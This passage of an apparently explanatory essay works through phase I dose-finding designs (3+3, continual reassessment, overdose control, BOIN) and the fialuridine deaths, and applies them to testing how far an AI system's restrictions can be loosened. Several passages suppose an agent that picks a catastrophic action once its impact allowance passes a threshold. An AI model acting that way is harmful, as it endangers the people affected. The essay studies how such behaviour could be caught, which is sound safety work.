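Let p be the true DLT rate at some level. The trial can go up from there in two ways. Either the first three patients all avoid a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³, or exactly one of them has a DLT and the next three all avoid one. Adding the two gives

P(up) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

Chow and colleagues published these chances for rates from 5 to 90 percent, and the formula gives the row for 1 percent:

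| True DLT rate | Chance of going up | Chance of no DLT in three patients | Chance of no DLT in six patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

The rule works well for the most toxic doses, at the bottom of this table. A dose that causes DLTs in 70 percent of patients will stop the trial 97 times in 100, after three to six patients have received it. This is roughly what the rule's users want, since they accept DLTs in only a fifth or a third of patients.

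The 3+3 design is very poor at catching rare harm, because the trial stops only after two patients at the same level have DLTs. When each patient's chance of a DLT, p, is small, the chance of stopping at a level is about 12p², so harm that is ten times rarer is about a hundred times less likely to stop the trial.

Suppose each of six levels causes a DLT in 1 percent of patients. The chance of passing all six without stopping is 0.9988⁶, or about 99.3 percent. About 83 percent of such trials have no DLTs, and nearly all the rest pass the top level despite having at least one. If the DLT is a week of low blood counts, this is the right outcome, since 1 percent is far below any usual target rate. If it is a death, investigators would presumably pause whatever the rule allowed, but both count the same under the rule.

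Nearly half of the escalation trials published from 2020 to 2022 never reached a maximum tolerated dose. When investigators test every planned dose without seeing enough dose-limiting toxicities, the drug may be mild, or the cohorts may have been too small to catch the harm it does, and investigators can't tell which from that result alone.

### What a clean record rules out

The rule of three, which came up earlier, follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance that n patients all avoid harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such luck would occur only 5 percent of the time:

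(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

For three patients, the shortcut gives a useless bound of 100 percent, and the exact equation gives 63 percent. *AplusB*, a free web tool for checking such designs (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2016), gives a 95 percent interval of 0 to 71 percent for the same result. Its upper limit is higher because the interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. For one DLT in six patients, the interval runs from 0.4 to 64 percent. A dose can therefore qualify as the MTD even though it could quite plausibly harm more than half the people who take it.

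When a trial escalates through several doses, the upper bound on the DLT rate is weakest at the highest dose. If harm never falls as the dose rises, investigators who test six levels in three patients each and see no DLTs have in effect 18 clean results for the lowest level, and they can put its DLT rate below about 15 percent. For the highest level they have three results and a bound of 63 percent. Clean results at low levels give no information about higher ones unless investigators assume a curve that connects them. The continual reassessment method (CRM) assumes such a curve and updates the model after every patient.

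### Criticisms from statisticians

Statisticians have mostly objected to the 3+3 on other grounds, including its lack of a stated target rate. Braun (2014), in *The current design of oncology phase I clinical trials*, writes that its only objective is an observed DLT rate of at most 33 percent. Many users take 33 percent to be the target, but Braun puts the real figure nearer 22 percent, and *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* gives a range of about 17 to 26 percent. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that the design is equally likely to escalate or not at a DLT rate of 29.7 percent. Investigators cannot set a different target, such as 5 percent.

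Wheeler and colleagues show the effect with four doses whose true DLT rates are 5, 10, 33 and 60 percent. If the target is 33 percent, the third dose is the right one. The 3+3 picks the second dose half the time and, by the formula above, the third only about 35 percent of the time. About 38 percent of trials also reach the fourth dose, where most patients have a DLT. So the design can recommend too low a dose and still expose some patients to one that is far too high.

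Another objection is that each decision depends only on the patients at the current level. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, call the rule "memoryless" for this reason. Suppose one trial has no DLTs at its first three levels, and another has one DLT in six patients at each of them. If three patients then tolerate the fourth level in each trial, the rule moves both trials up to the fifth, though most people would be more nervous about the second.

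The design also gives many patients doses that are probably too weak to help them. Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?*, examined 22 published 3+3 trials. In 21 of them, the first DLT occurred at or above the middle dose level, so the patients treated before then had received the lower doses.

Silva and colleagues then asked which doses two newer designs, the CRM and the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), would have chosen from the same data with a target DLT rate of 25 percent. BOIN compares the observed DLT rate at each dose with limits set in advance. The CRM chose the published MTD in 12 trials, one level higher in nine and one level lower in one. BOIN chose the published MTD in 14 and one level higher in eight. In a lymphoma trial, for example, the 3+3 had selected a dose at which one of 12 patients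 had a DLT. At the next dose up, three of 12 had one, which matches the 25 percent target.

Much of this disagreement seems to be about the target DLT rate. The 3+3 rejects any dose where more than one patient in six has a DLT, so a design that aims for 25 percent will often pick a higher dose from the same data. The re-analysis can't show which choice was right because, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the true MTD of a real drug. Their results matter most to someone who wants a 25 percent target.

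O'Quigley and Zohar had earlier re-analysed four trials with the CRM. They got the published MTD every time, but estimated that the CRM would have given it to more patients. In a trial of the cancer drug lurtotecan, the share of patients on the MTD would have risen from 30 to 49 percent, and the gains in the other three trials were similar. These gains are a better argument against the 3+3 than a different MTD would be, because they do not depend on a disputed target.

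### The case for keeping it

Kurzrock, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Moving Beyond 3+3*, reject the idea that doctors keep the 3+3 out of stubbornness. They argue that it performs best in the real world, finding the correct dose and the important side effects with acceptable precision, and that the case against it rests almost entirely on simulations. The re-analyses slightly weaken the point about simulations. The claim about real-world performance is also open to question, because nobody can confirm that the 3+3 found the true MTD if the true MTD is unknown.

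The newer designs don't always do better in simulations. *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design* (Hinsley, 2019) compared the 3+3 and the CRM in trials with three dose levels and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 found the correct dose in 45.7 percent of simulated trials. The CRM averaged between 36.1 and 49.3 percent, depending on its cohort size and on the investigators' starting guesses about toxicity. Silva and colleagues also think the 3+3 does about as well with three levels, and that the newer designs do better when there are more.

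It is harder to settle whether the 3+3 is cautious. Simulations suggest that it overdoses slightly fewer patients than the CRM. But Paoletti and colleagues cite a review of real trials in which an average of nine patients received doses above the MTD under the 3+3 or accelerated titration, compared with four under the CRM. They warn that investigators may have chosen the CRM for different sorts of drugs. They also acknowledge that the 3+3 has the advantage of being less affected by a single early DLT, which might be a symptom of the cancer that doctors blamed on the drug.

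Another advantage of the 3+3 is that anyone on the ward can check whether the team has followed the rule. Even so, when Silva and colleagues selected their trials, they excluded 10 of 34 because the investigators had departed from the 3+3 in practice or added a dose after starting.

### Three episodes at a caution setting

To apply the rule to an AI system, designers would define in advance which harms count, run three episodes at the most cautious setting, and loosen that setting by one level if none caused harm. They would run three more episodes after one harmful episode and stop after two harmful ones.

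Three episodes would be enough to expose a setting at which most episodes go wrong. In TurnTrout's examples, one would be enough, because the agent always faces the same choice and picks the catastrophe every time once the impact allowance is too large. That is useful in a simulation, but in the real world the catastrophe would already have happened.

Most deployed systems face varied situations, and harm may occur in only a few of them. Suppose a quantilizer's base policy causes serious harm in one episode in 1,000. Under Taylor's bound, that rate could rise to as much as 1 percent at q = 0.1 and 10 percent at q = 0.01. If it rose to those limits, the 3+3 would still approve all three levels about nine times in ten. The designers would then have a system that causes serious harm a hundred times as often as the base policy, and they would probably have seen no more than one or two incidents.

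There is no good reason for them to stay with three. Braun explains that time, money and the supply of patients determine the size of Phase I trials more than any statistical goal does. AI designers can often run hundreds of episodes overnight. Wheeler and colleagues treat the 3+3 as one member of a family of "A + B" designs, in which the investigators choose the size of both groups. Designers could keep the rule and make each group a hundred times larger:

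| True rate of harm per episode | Chance of loosening, 3+3 | Chance of loosening, 300+300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | above 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.3% | above 0.999 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.91 | close to 0 |

With the larger groups, the quantilizer would most likely pass at q = 1 and fail at q = 0.1, leaving the designers with the base policy. They could make the test even stricter by requiring the 3,000 clean episodes that rule out a rate above one in 1,000. Since they stop at the first failure, the chance of getting past the first level that exceeds this rate is at most 5 percent, however long the ladder is. But the stricter test would also raise false alarms, since a level that does harm only once in 10,000 episodes would fail about a quarter of the time.

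Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Current issues in dose-finding designs*, call small samples a "false economy" even in medicine, because they often lead to the choice of an unsafe or ineffective dose. Small samples save even less in AI testing, as long as any harm in the test is minor and visible to the testers. Overman and Bayati's 300 software problems met both conditions, because the security flaws were planted and nobody used the patches. A live system meets neither, since at a harm rate of 1 percent, a group of 300 real episodes would hurt about three people or businesses, and some of the harm might go unnoticed.

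The episodes must also differ from one another. If 300 tasks are minor variations on ten situations, and the system behaves the same way in every version of a situation, the designers have only ten independent results. If all ten are clean, the upper bound is about 26 percent, compared with 1 percent for 300 independent clean results.

Besides using larger groups, designers can learn more by counting less serious events. Paoletti and colleagues describe 54 trials that recorded 25,000 side effects possibly related to treatment, of which only the 161 DLTs counted towards the MTD. They think that sample size and this narrow measure limit dose-finding more than the choice of design does. AI designers usually have complete logs, so they could also count lesser incidents, such as attempts at forbidden actions that a filter blocked. A group of 300 episodes might contain dozens of these before it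 contained one serious harm. They would be a useful warning only if they had the same causes as the serious harms.

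## The continual reassessment method: a model updated after every patient

Unlike the 3+3, the continual reassessment method (CRM) links all doses with a curve, so a result at one dose changes the estimates for the others. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced it in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They wanted to reconcile a dosing experiment with a doctor's duty to treat each patient well, so they proposed giving every patient the dose that looks best at the time. As O'Quigley and Conaway describe it, the next patient gets the dose the investigators would recommend if the trial stopped there.

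The continual reassessment method might appeal to someone loosening an AI system's restrictions, because its curve estimates the harm at a looser setting before anyone tries it. But the estimate depends partly on the designer's prior guesses, and almost entirely on them when harm is very rare.

### From guesses to a dose

Investigators start by guessing the DLT rate at each dose, and these guesses are called the skeleton. They then choose a formula with one adjustable number that moves all the guesses up or down together, and decide how probable each value of that number is. After each patient or cohort, they update those probabilities with Bayes' theorem, re-estimate the DLT rate at every dose, and give the next patient the dose whose estimate is closest to the target rate.

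A formula with one adjustable number can't reproduce most real curves. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher accepted this because the formula only has to be roughly right near the target. In *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) explain that adding a second number would describe the whole curve better but might make the trial take longer to reach the MTD.

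### A worked example

Suppose a drug has four doses, and the investigators guess DLT rates of 0.05, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.40. The target is 0.25. The true rate at each dose is assumed to be the guess raised to the power t. If t is 1 the guesses are right, if t is 0.5 the drug is more toxic than they thought, and if t is 2 it is less toxic. (A real trial would allow a continuous range of values.)

| Value of t | Prior probability | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
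|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.224 | 0.346 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.160 |

The first three patients receive dose 1 and none has a DLT. For each t, the investigators multiply the prior probability by the chance of that result:

- t = 0.5: 0.25 × (1 − 0.224)³ = 0.117
- t = 1: 0.50 × (1 − 0.05)³ = 0.429
- t = 2: 0.25 × (1 − 0.0025)³ = 0.248

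These add up to 0.794. Dividing each by the total gives new probabilities of 0.15, 0.54 and 0.31. The estimate for a dose is the average of its three possible rates, weighted by these probabilities. For dose 3 it is

0.15 × 0.500 + 0.54 × 0.250 + 0.31 × 0.063 ≈ 0.23.

The estimates for doses 2 and 4 are about 0.12 and 0.36, so dose 3 is closest to the target. But nobody has taken dose 2 yet, and most CRM trials forbid skipping an untested dose, so the next three patients get dose 2.

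One of them has a DLT. The chance of this result is 3p(1 − p)², where p is the rate at dose 2 under each value of t. The same procedure now gives:

| | Probability of t = 0.5 | Estimate, dose 1 | Estimate, dose 2 | Estimate, dose 3 | Estimate, dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| After 0 DLTs in 3 at dose 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
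| After 1 DLT in 3 at dose 2 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Dose 3 is still closest to the target, since 0.31 is 0.06 away and 0.18 is 0.07 away. The plain method therefore raises the dose just after a third of the cohort had a DLT.

### Refusing to go up after a bad result

Many doctors would object to that step. In *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Cheung (2010) sets out a principle called coherence, under which investigators never raise the dose immediately after a patient has a DLT and never lower it immediately after a patient has none. When patients arrive in groups, investigators may not raise the dose if the share of the last group with DLTs is at or above the target. One in three exceeds the target of 0.25, so a coherent trial stays at dose 2.

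The basic Bayesian CRM is coherent when it assigns doses to one patient at a time. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, point out that it can lose this property when investigators add their own rules. In the example, the no-skipping rule causes this loss. Dose 3 already had the best estimate before the DLT, but the rule had held the trial one level below it. The DLT made dose 3 look worse, but its estimate was still the best, so the trial escalated to it. AI designers who add safety rules to a statistical model one at a time could have the same problem, and would need to check how the rules behave together.

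A milder fix is to choose the dose whose estimated toxicity risk is closest to the target without exceeding it. Wheeler and colleagues list this as a more conservative option that may take longer to reach the MTD. Here it also keeps the trial at dose 2.

### Overdose control

The low estimate of 0.18 for dose 2 is an average over three quite different possibilities. There is now a probability of about 0.29 that t is 0.5, in which case the true rate at dose 2 is 0.346, well above the target. In 1998, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which sets a limit, often 0.25, on the probability that the next dose is above the MTD and picks the highest dose within that limit. In the example, dose 2 exceeds the limit, so the trial returns to dose 1, which is below the target under all three values of t.

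The limit also reflects how much worse investigators consider an overdose than an underdose. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that for a limit α, EWOC treats each unit of dose above the MTD as (1 − α)/α times as bad as a unit below it. At α = 0.25, a dose 10 milligrams too high counts three times as much as one 10 milligrams too low, and at α = 0.5 the two count equally.

The extra caution slows escalation only slightly in the example. If three more patients take dose 1 without a DLT, the probability that dose 2 is too toxic falls from 0.29 to 0.18, and the trial can return to dose 2. If the trial had instead stayed at dose 2 and three more patients had taken it without a DLT, the trial would move to dose 3, whose probability of being too toxic would be about 0.14.

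Investigators used this kind of limit in a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020), each new patient got the largest dose with less than a 25 percent probability that the DLT risk exceeded 33 percent. Investigators can also relax the limit during the trial. Tighiouart and Rogatko did this in a 1999 trial of the cancer drug R115777, with doses from 60 to 600 milligrams per square metre. They raised α gradually from 0.3 to 0.5, reasoning that a severe overdose becomes less likely as they learn more about the MTD. After 33 patients, the recommended dose for the next one was 328 milligrams, but the MTD was still quite uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 160 to 536.

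Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) point out in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* that when the limit is relaxed, some versions of EWOC can recommend an incoherent increase, such as a higher dose right after a DLT. Suppose the investigators in the worked example had planned to raise the limit from 0.25 to 0.30 after the second cohort. Dose 2 would then be allowed, and so would dose 3, because the only value of t that puts dose 3 above 0.25 has a probability of 0.29, which is under the new limit. The trial would go up to dose 3 right after a DLT, only because the schedule relaxed the limit at that point.

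A planned relaxation of caution is hard to justify for an AI system. It makes sense for a drug because each patient adds to what investigators know about the same molecule. Retraining an AI system to loosen it changes the system, so earlier results may not have reduced uncertainty about the next level by much.

### Interval designs and what regulators accept

Some statisticians have tried to keep most of the CRM's accuracy without its calculations. BOIN, for example, needs only the observed DLT rate at the current dose. For a 25 percent target, the usual version is based on which true rate, 15, 25 or 35 percent, best fits the results. In practice, investigators raise the dose if the observed rate is at most 19.7 percent, lower it if the rate is at least 29.8 percent, and otherwise keep it the same. They can print all the decisions before the trial starts.

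In the worked example, one DLT in three is 33 percent, so BOIN goes back to dose 1. The same six patients therefore lead to three different doses:

| Rule | Next dose |
|---|---|
| CRM, estimate closest to the target | 3 |
| CRM, closest estimate at or below the target | 2 |
| CRM with coherence | 2 |
| 3+3 | 2 |
| CRM with an overdose limit of 0.25 | 1 |
| BOIN | 1 |

In December 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designated BOIN "fit-for-purpose" for finding the MTD, meaning that the agency had evaluated the design and publicly accepted it for that use. The FDA's *Drug Development Tools* still lists BOIN. However, the agency's *Determination Letter* covers only the version that gives the three candidate rates equal weight at the start. The reviewers had found technical problems in the derivation published in 2015, and BOIN's developer revised it. The reviewers also said that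 the design may estimate toxicity badly if side effects appear late or do not rise steadily with dose. The assumptions that harm appears promptly and rises steadily are two of those that AI systems are most likely to break.

The FDA hasn't made BOIN compulsory. Its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, mentions both the CRM and BOIN, and adds that the MTD may be the wrong goal for modern targeted drugs. *TrialDesignBench* presents the field as having moved from the 3+3 to the CRM and then to BOIN. This history may not be neutral, because one of the paper's authors, Ying Yuan, submitted BOIN to the FDA.

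### How often the designs find the right dose

*Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, an article about a kidney disease, compared the CRM with the 3+3 in 10,000 simulated trials of each of four imaginary drugs. The right dose was the one with a DLT rate of 30 percent. Each CRM trial needed about 12 patients.

| True DLT rates at doses 1 to 4 | Right dose, CRM | Right dose, 3+3 | Dose too high, CRM | Dose too high, 3+3 |
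|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 40, 60% | 62.2% | 34.6% | 26.9% | 15.2% |
| 5, 5, 30, 30% | 72.4% | 46.4% | none possible | none possible |
| 5, 10, 15, 30% | 42.4% | 30.5% | none possible | none possible |
| 0, 25, 30, 45% | 33.9% | 25.0% | 12.4% | 4.6% |

The CRM chose the right dose more often than the 3+3 for every drug. When the 3+3 was wrong, it mostly chose too low a dose. For the first drug, it chose dose 1, which harms nobody, in half of the trials. But for every drug with doses that were too high, the CRM chose such a dose considerably more often than the 3+3 did, and almost three times as often for the last drug. A cancer doctor might accept that in return for a stronger treatment, but someone who thinks the next level could be catastrophic would probably prefer the 3+3's mistakes.

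EWOC reduces this problem. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih in which EWOC gave fewer patients doses above the true MTD than several versions of the CRM did. EWOC found the MTD more slowly than the CRM when its limit was fixed, and about as fast when the limit was gradually relaxed.

The averages from Hinsley's simulations don't show how much the CRM's accuracy depends on the starting guesses. Depending on the drug's true toxicity, the 3+3 picked the right dose in 30 to 63 percent of trials, while the CRM with one set of guesses did so in 10 to 81 percent. The CRM can therefore give a team a much better or much worse trial than the 3+3, depending on how well the team guesses.

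Larger groups can make up for a simple rule. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* tested eleven designs with a target toxicity rate of about 20 percent. A version of the 3+3 with groups of five found the MTD as accurately as the model-based designs on two of three toxicity curves, though it needed more patients. AI designers who can run episodes with few resources have less to gain from a model than doctors do. A model helps them most when episodes are resource-intensive or risky.

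### Getting stuck at a low dose

Without the formula, a design that assumes only that toxicity never falls as the dose rises can go wrong after a single DLT, as Cheung shows. Suppose the target DLT rate is 0.20 and patients are treated in groups of two. The first two tolerate dose 1, but one of the next two has a DLT at dose 2. The estimated DLT rates are now 0 at dose 1 and 0.50 at dose 2. Dose 1 is closer to the target, so the trial goes back down.

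After that, every patient gets dose 1, no matter how many of them go without a DLT. Without a formula to connect the doses, those results can't lower the estimate for dose 2, and nobody takes dose 2 again to correct it. Suppose dose 2 is the right dose, with a true DLT rate of 0.20. The chance that at least one of the first two patients to take it has a DLT is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so Cheung concludes that the trial gets stuck at least 36 percent of the time.

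The CRM avoids this trap because its curve connects the doses, so results at one dose change the estimates for the others. In the worked example, three clean results at dose 1 were enough to reopen dose 2. An AI developer could easily create the trap by accident, with a rule that returns a system to its previous setting after an incident and keeps it there until the estimated harm at the looser setting improves. If no one runs the looser setting, the estimate never improves. That may be the right outcome when the harm is catastrophic, though the developer should choose it deliberately. When the harm is minor, one unlucky episode could keep a useful system at the stricter setting permanently.

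### Treating people well and learning the right dose

Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) found a more general problem. In *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, they prove that no design is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right dose for every possible rising toxicity curve. Investigators who always give the current best estimate of the MTD therefore cannot be sure of finding it, however many patients they enrol, unless they make strong assumptions about the curve.

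The proof compares two drugs that are identical except at dose 3. Dose 2 is right for the first drug and dose 3 for the second. Suppose a design testing the first drug settles on dose 2 after some finite run of results. The second drug could produce the same run by chance, and the design would then settle on dose 2 again, this time wrongly. Because the design never tries dose 3 afterwards, the trial never produces the data that would reveal the mistake.

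The remedy is to keep using two neighbouring doses, one whose toxicity rate seems slightly below the target and one whose rate seems slightly above. Azriel and colleagues prove that this eventually identifies the MTD for any rising toxicity curve. But doctors must knowingly give many patients a dose that isn't the current best guess. Their simulations compared the CRM with a two-dose design by Mukerjee, on a steep curve with a target of 30 percent. After 50 patients, each design had found the right dose in about 65 percent of trials, but the CRM had given it to 51 percent of patients and Mukerjee's design to 37 percent.

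On a flatter curve the CRM did worse, finding the right dose in 27 percent of trials against 34 percent for Mukerjee's design, and no design was right much more than a third of the time. These figures need some caution, because the paper lists the third dose as correct when the fourth is closest to the target by the paper's own rates. For trials of ordinary size, then, the theorem matters less than the shape of the curve.

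Machine learning researchers study this conflict between using the best option known so far and exploring others as the "multi-armed bandit" problem. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) applies it to drug trials. AI designers can often avoid the conflict by exploring in a sandbox, where no one depends on the result, but in live use they face it in a harsher form than doctors do. Under Mukerjee's design, they would run about half of all episodes at a setting that appears to exceed the acceptable rate of harm. That may be tolerable when the harm is a clumsy email, but when it is a catastrophe, they have to give up on learning exactly where the limit lies.

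### Initial guesses for an AI system

Doctors base their guesses on laboratory and animal work, previous trials and clinical experience. They then simulate the trial and adjust the prior until its recommendations look sensible. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*, note that investigators have little guidance on choosing a skeleton. They had earlier re-analysed a trial of the cancer drug AZD3514 with six different skeletons. With any of the six, the model would have put fewer patients on doses that were too weak or too toxic than the 3+3 did. Bad guesses therefore don't always ruin a trial, at least when the target is high enough for DLTs to correct them.

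AI designers could use comparable sources, such as sandbox runs at each setting or incident records from an earlier version. For a quantilizer, the ceilings from Taylor's bound would make a cautious skeleton. All of this depends on the deployed system behaving as the sandboxed or earlier one did, much as the choice of a first dose depends on people reacting like the animals.

The smooth curve is harder to defend than the guesses, because an agent like TurnTrout's switches to the catastrophe once its impact allowance passes a single threshold. Suppose designers put four impact allowances on the ladder from the worked example, and the threshold lies between the third and the fourth, so the true rate of harm at the fourth level is 100 percent. After three clean episodes at each of the first three levels, the estimated rate of harm at the fourth falls from 0.40 to 0.26. That is very close to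 the target, so the plain CRM moves up. Overdose control blocks the move at first, because the estimated probability that level 4 is too harmful is still 0.39. After three more clean episodes at level 3, that probability drops just below 0.25, and overdose control allows level 4 as well.

No value of t could have described this system. Any t that put the fourth level at 0.90 would also have put the first at about 0.71, and the first few clean episodes would have ruled that out. The 3+3 design would also have escalated, and sooner, but it would not have given the designers a number that appeared to show level 4 becoming safer.

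The designers also need to decide which episodes belong on the same curve. Tighiouart and Rogatko discuss a trial of the drug naptumomab estafenatox, where ignoring an important predictor of toxicity led to severe side effects in many patients and doses that were too low for many others. Investigators can include such predictors in the model, so that each kind of patient has its own MTD. An AI system might need separate levels for drafting text and making payments, because thousands of harmless drafts would make the payments look safe if the designers pooled the two.

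### What target rate could anyone defend?

Investigators in a CRM trial must choose the target rate of side effects before they start. Tighiouart and Rogatko explain that the target is relatively high for reversible side effects and low for life-threatening ones. The target for a catastrophe would need to be far below the usual 20 to 33 percent.

A low rate per episode can also be misleading. At one catastrophe per million episodes, a system that handles a million episodes a day would cause one a day on average. To keep the average to one per century, its designers would need a rate of about one in 37 billion. By the rule of three, they would have to observe about 110 billion episodes without a catastrophe to rule out a higher rate, which would take three centuries of normal use.

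With targets this low and no harmful events, the prior makes the decision. O'Quigley and Conaway describe priors that work like imaginary data, and this makes the effect easy to see. Suppose three teams consider the same new setting with a target of one catastrophe in a million episodes. Each expresses its prior as one imagined catastrophe in some number of imagined episodes, and then all three see 3,000 clean episodes at that setting:

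| | Estimate before | Estimate after 3,000 clean episodes | Below the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried team | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | No, before or after |
| Moderate team | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 103,000 | No, before or after |
| Confident team | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10.003 million | Yes, before and after |

None of the teams changes its decision. The worried team would need 999,000 clean episodes before approving the setting, and the confident team would have approved it without a test. With a target of 25 percent, by contrast, a team that began with one imagined DLT in two patients would change its decision after only three patients without a DLT, because its estimate would fall to 1 in 5.

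Leaving out the prior does not help. O'Quigley and Conaway explain that, without one, the model gives no usable estimate until at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not. If no patient has had a DLT, the estimated rate is zero at every dose, or the formula may give no answer. Investigators who use this version therefore raise the dose by a simpler rule until the first DLT, then switch to the model. Designers who applied this procedure to catastrophes would keep loosening the system until the first catastrophe.

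The prior also limits overdose control. Designers who think overshooting is a million times worse than undershooting would set α at about one in a million. They could then try a new level only if they already put the probability that it was too loose below α. In the worked example, the investigators began with a probability of 0.25 that the drug was much more toxic than their guesses, and a few dozen patients without toxicity would not lower that enough. The evidence would have to come from outside the trial, for example from an argument for TurnTrout's impact ratio or a physical limit on what the system can reach.

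A target rate is easier to defend for harm that people can notice and repair, such as a faulty patch that a reviewer catches. Designers could set it at or somewhat below the rate for the people or software now doing the work. They would need enough episodes to see such faults regularly, so that the data could correct a bad guess within a reasonable time. They should also treat the target as a ceiling, because the plain CRM aims for the target and will loosen a system that does less harm than the target allows. For catastrophes, designers would need a separate condition that they can justify before the first episode, and no run of clean results at lower settings should count as meeting it.

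## Fialuridine: harm that appeared after the observation window

The 3+3 and the continual reassessment method count only harm that appears within the observation window. In 1993 the hepatitis B drug fialuridine killed five of the 15 patients in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), although patients in shorter trials had seemed to tolerate it well. The US government commissioned an independent review, which the Institute of Medicine published as *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995).

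### Longer courses at lower doses

Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA and disrupts the virus as it copies itself. Investigators gave it to patients for longer in each successive trial:

| Trial | Patients | Planned course | Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Largest total per course (mg per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | 43 | 2 weeks | 0.1 to 1.7 | 24 |
| 1992 | 24 | 4 weeks | 0.05 to 0.5 | 14 |
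| 1993 | 15 | 24 weeks | 0.1 or 0.25 | 42 |

The investigators lengthened the courses because the virus kept coming back. Nine patients in the four-week trial had no detectable virus after treatment, but a year later it had returned in six of them. To keep the total dose from rising too much, they lowered the daily dose. The 1993 trial was therefore a step down in daily dose from levels patients had already tolerated, but a step up in total dose, to three times the maximum in the four-week trial.

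Total dose doesn't fully explain the harm either. One man took 1,353 milligrams in the four-week trial with only mild nausea and a bout of muscle cramps, while a woman in the 1993 trial became fatally ill after 551 milligrams. Eleven of the 15 patients in the 1993 trial had taken the drug before. The harm may have depended on total dose, length of treatment or repeated exposure, but the Institute of Medicine concluded that there were too few patients to tell.

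### Eight good weeks

The first ten patients started treatment between 23 March and 21 April 1993. The investigators already knew them from the four-week trial and enrolled them without the usual delay to watch for toxicity. For eight weeks the patients had only mild side effects, and the amount of virus in their blood fell steeply.

In early June the patients' nausea, vomiting and cramps got worse. The investigators met the trial's sponsor, the drug company Eli Lilly, on 22 June and decided to continue for another week, because six of the ten patients no longer had detectable virus. Three days later a man who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went to hospital with a failing liver. The investigators ended the trial the next day.

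That was too late for six others. According to the Institute of Medicine, one of them had no new complaints and a well-functioning liver when doctors examined him on 26 June, but he died on 16 July. Of the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months, seven developed severe toxicity. Five died, and two survived with liver transplants. The five patients who had taken it for less than a month had no symptoms.

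### Deaths with other explanations

The four-week trial had produced a warning. A 59-year-old man completed his course in August 1992 without serious side effects, then developed liver failure and died about four months after the course ended.

The investigators discussed his death at length with colleagues, the sponsor and the FDA. They thought the drug was an unlikely cause because so much time had passed and he had since had surgery and taken other medicines. They still told patients in the next trial about the death, and it helped the investigators recognize the toxicity in June 1993. The Institute of Medicine regards him as the first clear victim.

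A single death was also weak statistical evidence. The committee assumed that 2 to 4 percent of such patients would die in a year anyway. At those rates, the chance of at least one death among 24 patients in six months is 21 to 38 percent.

The record of four patients in the two-week trial who took a second course looks more suspicious, since three of them died within six months. These patients also had HIV, and the committee assumed that 10 to 20 percent of them would die in a year. Even at 20 percent, the chance of at least three of the four dying in six months is only about 0.4 percent. The investigators had heard of only two of the deaths when the 1993 trial began, and the chance of at least two is about 5 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the case, because anyone who searches old records for clusters will find some. The committee also found other causes more plausible for all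 three deaths. But a tally of repeat courses would have given the investigators a reason to hesitate before giving 11 people another course.

### A warning sign that looked like success

Damaged liver cells release enzymes into the blood, so doctors usually treat a rise in these enzymes as a sign of harm. In hepatitis B, the enzymes also rise when the body clears the virus. Eight of the nine patients who cleared it in the four-week trial had such a rise. The 1993 protocol therefore had no rule for lowering the dose when enzymes rose. The investigators, sponsors and FDA had discussed this and did not want to stop treatment in patients who were getting better.

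The enzymes turned out to be a poor measure of the poisoning, so it is too simple to say that the investigators mistook the poisoning for a cure. In the seven severely ill patients, enzyme levels rose on average to less than twice their earlier level. Bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, rose more than tenfold, but in several patients it stayed normal until after they had stopped the drug. Stopping the trial when bilirubin rose would often have been too late, and a rule based on enzymes might have stopped it for the wrong reason.

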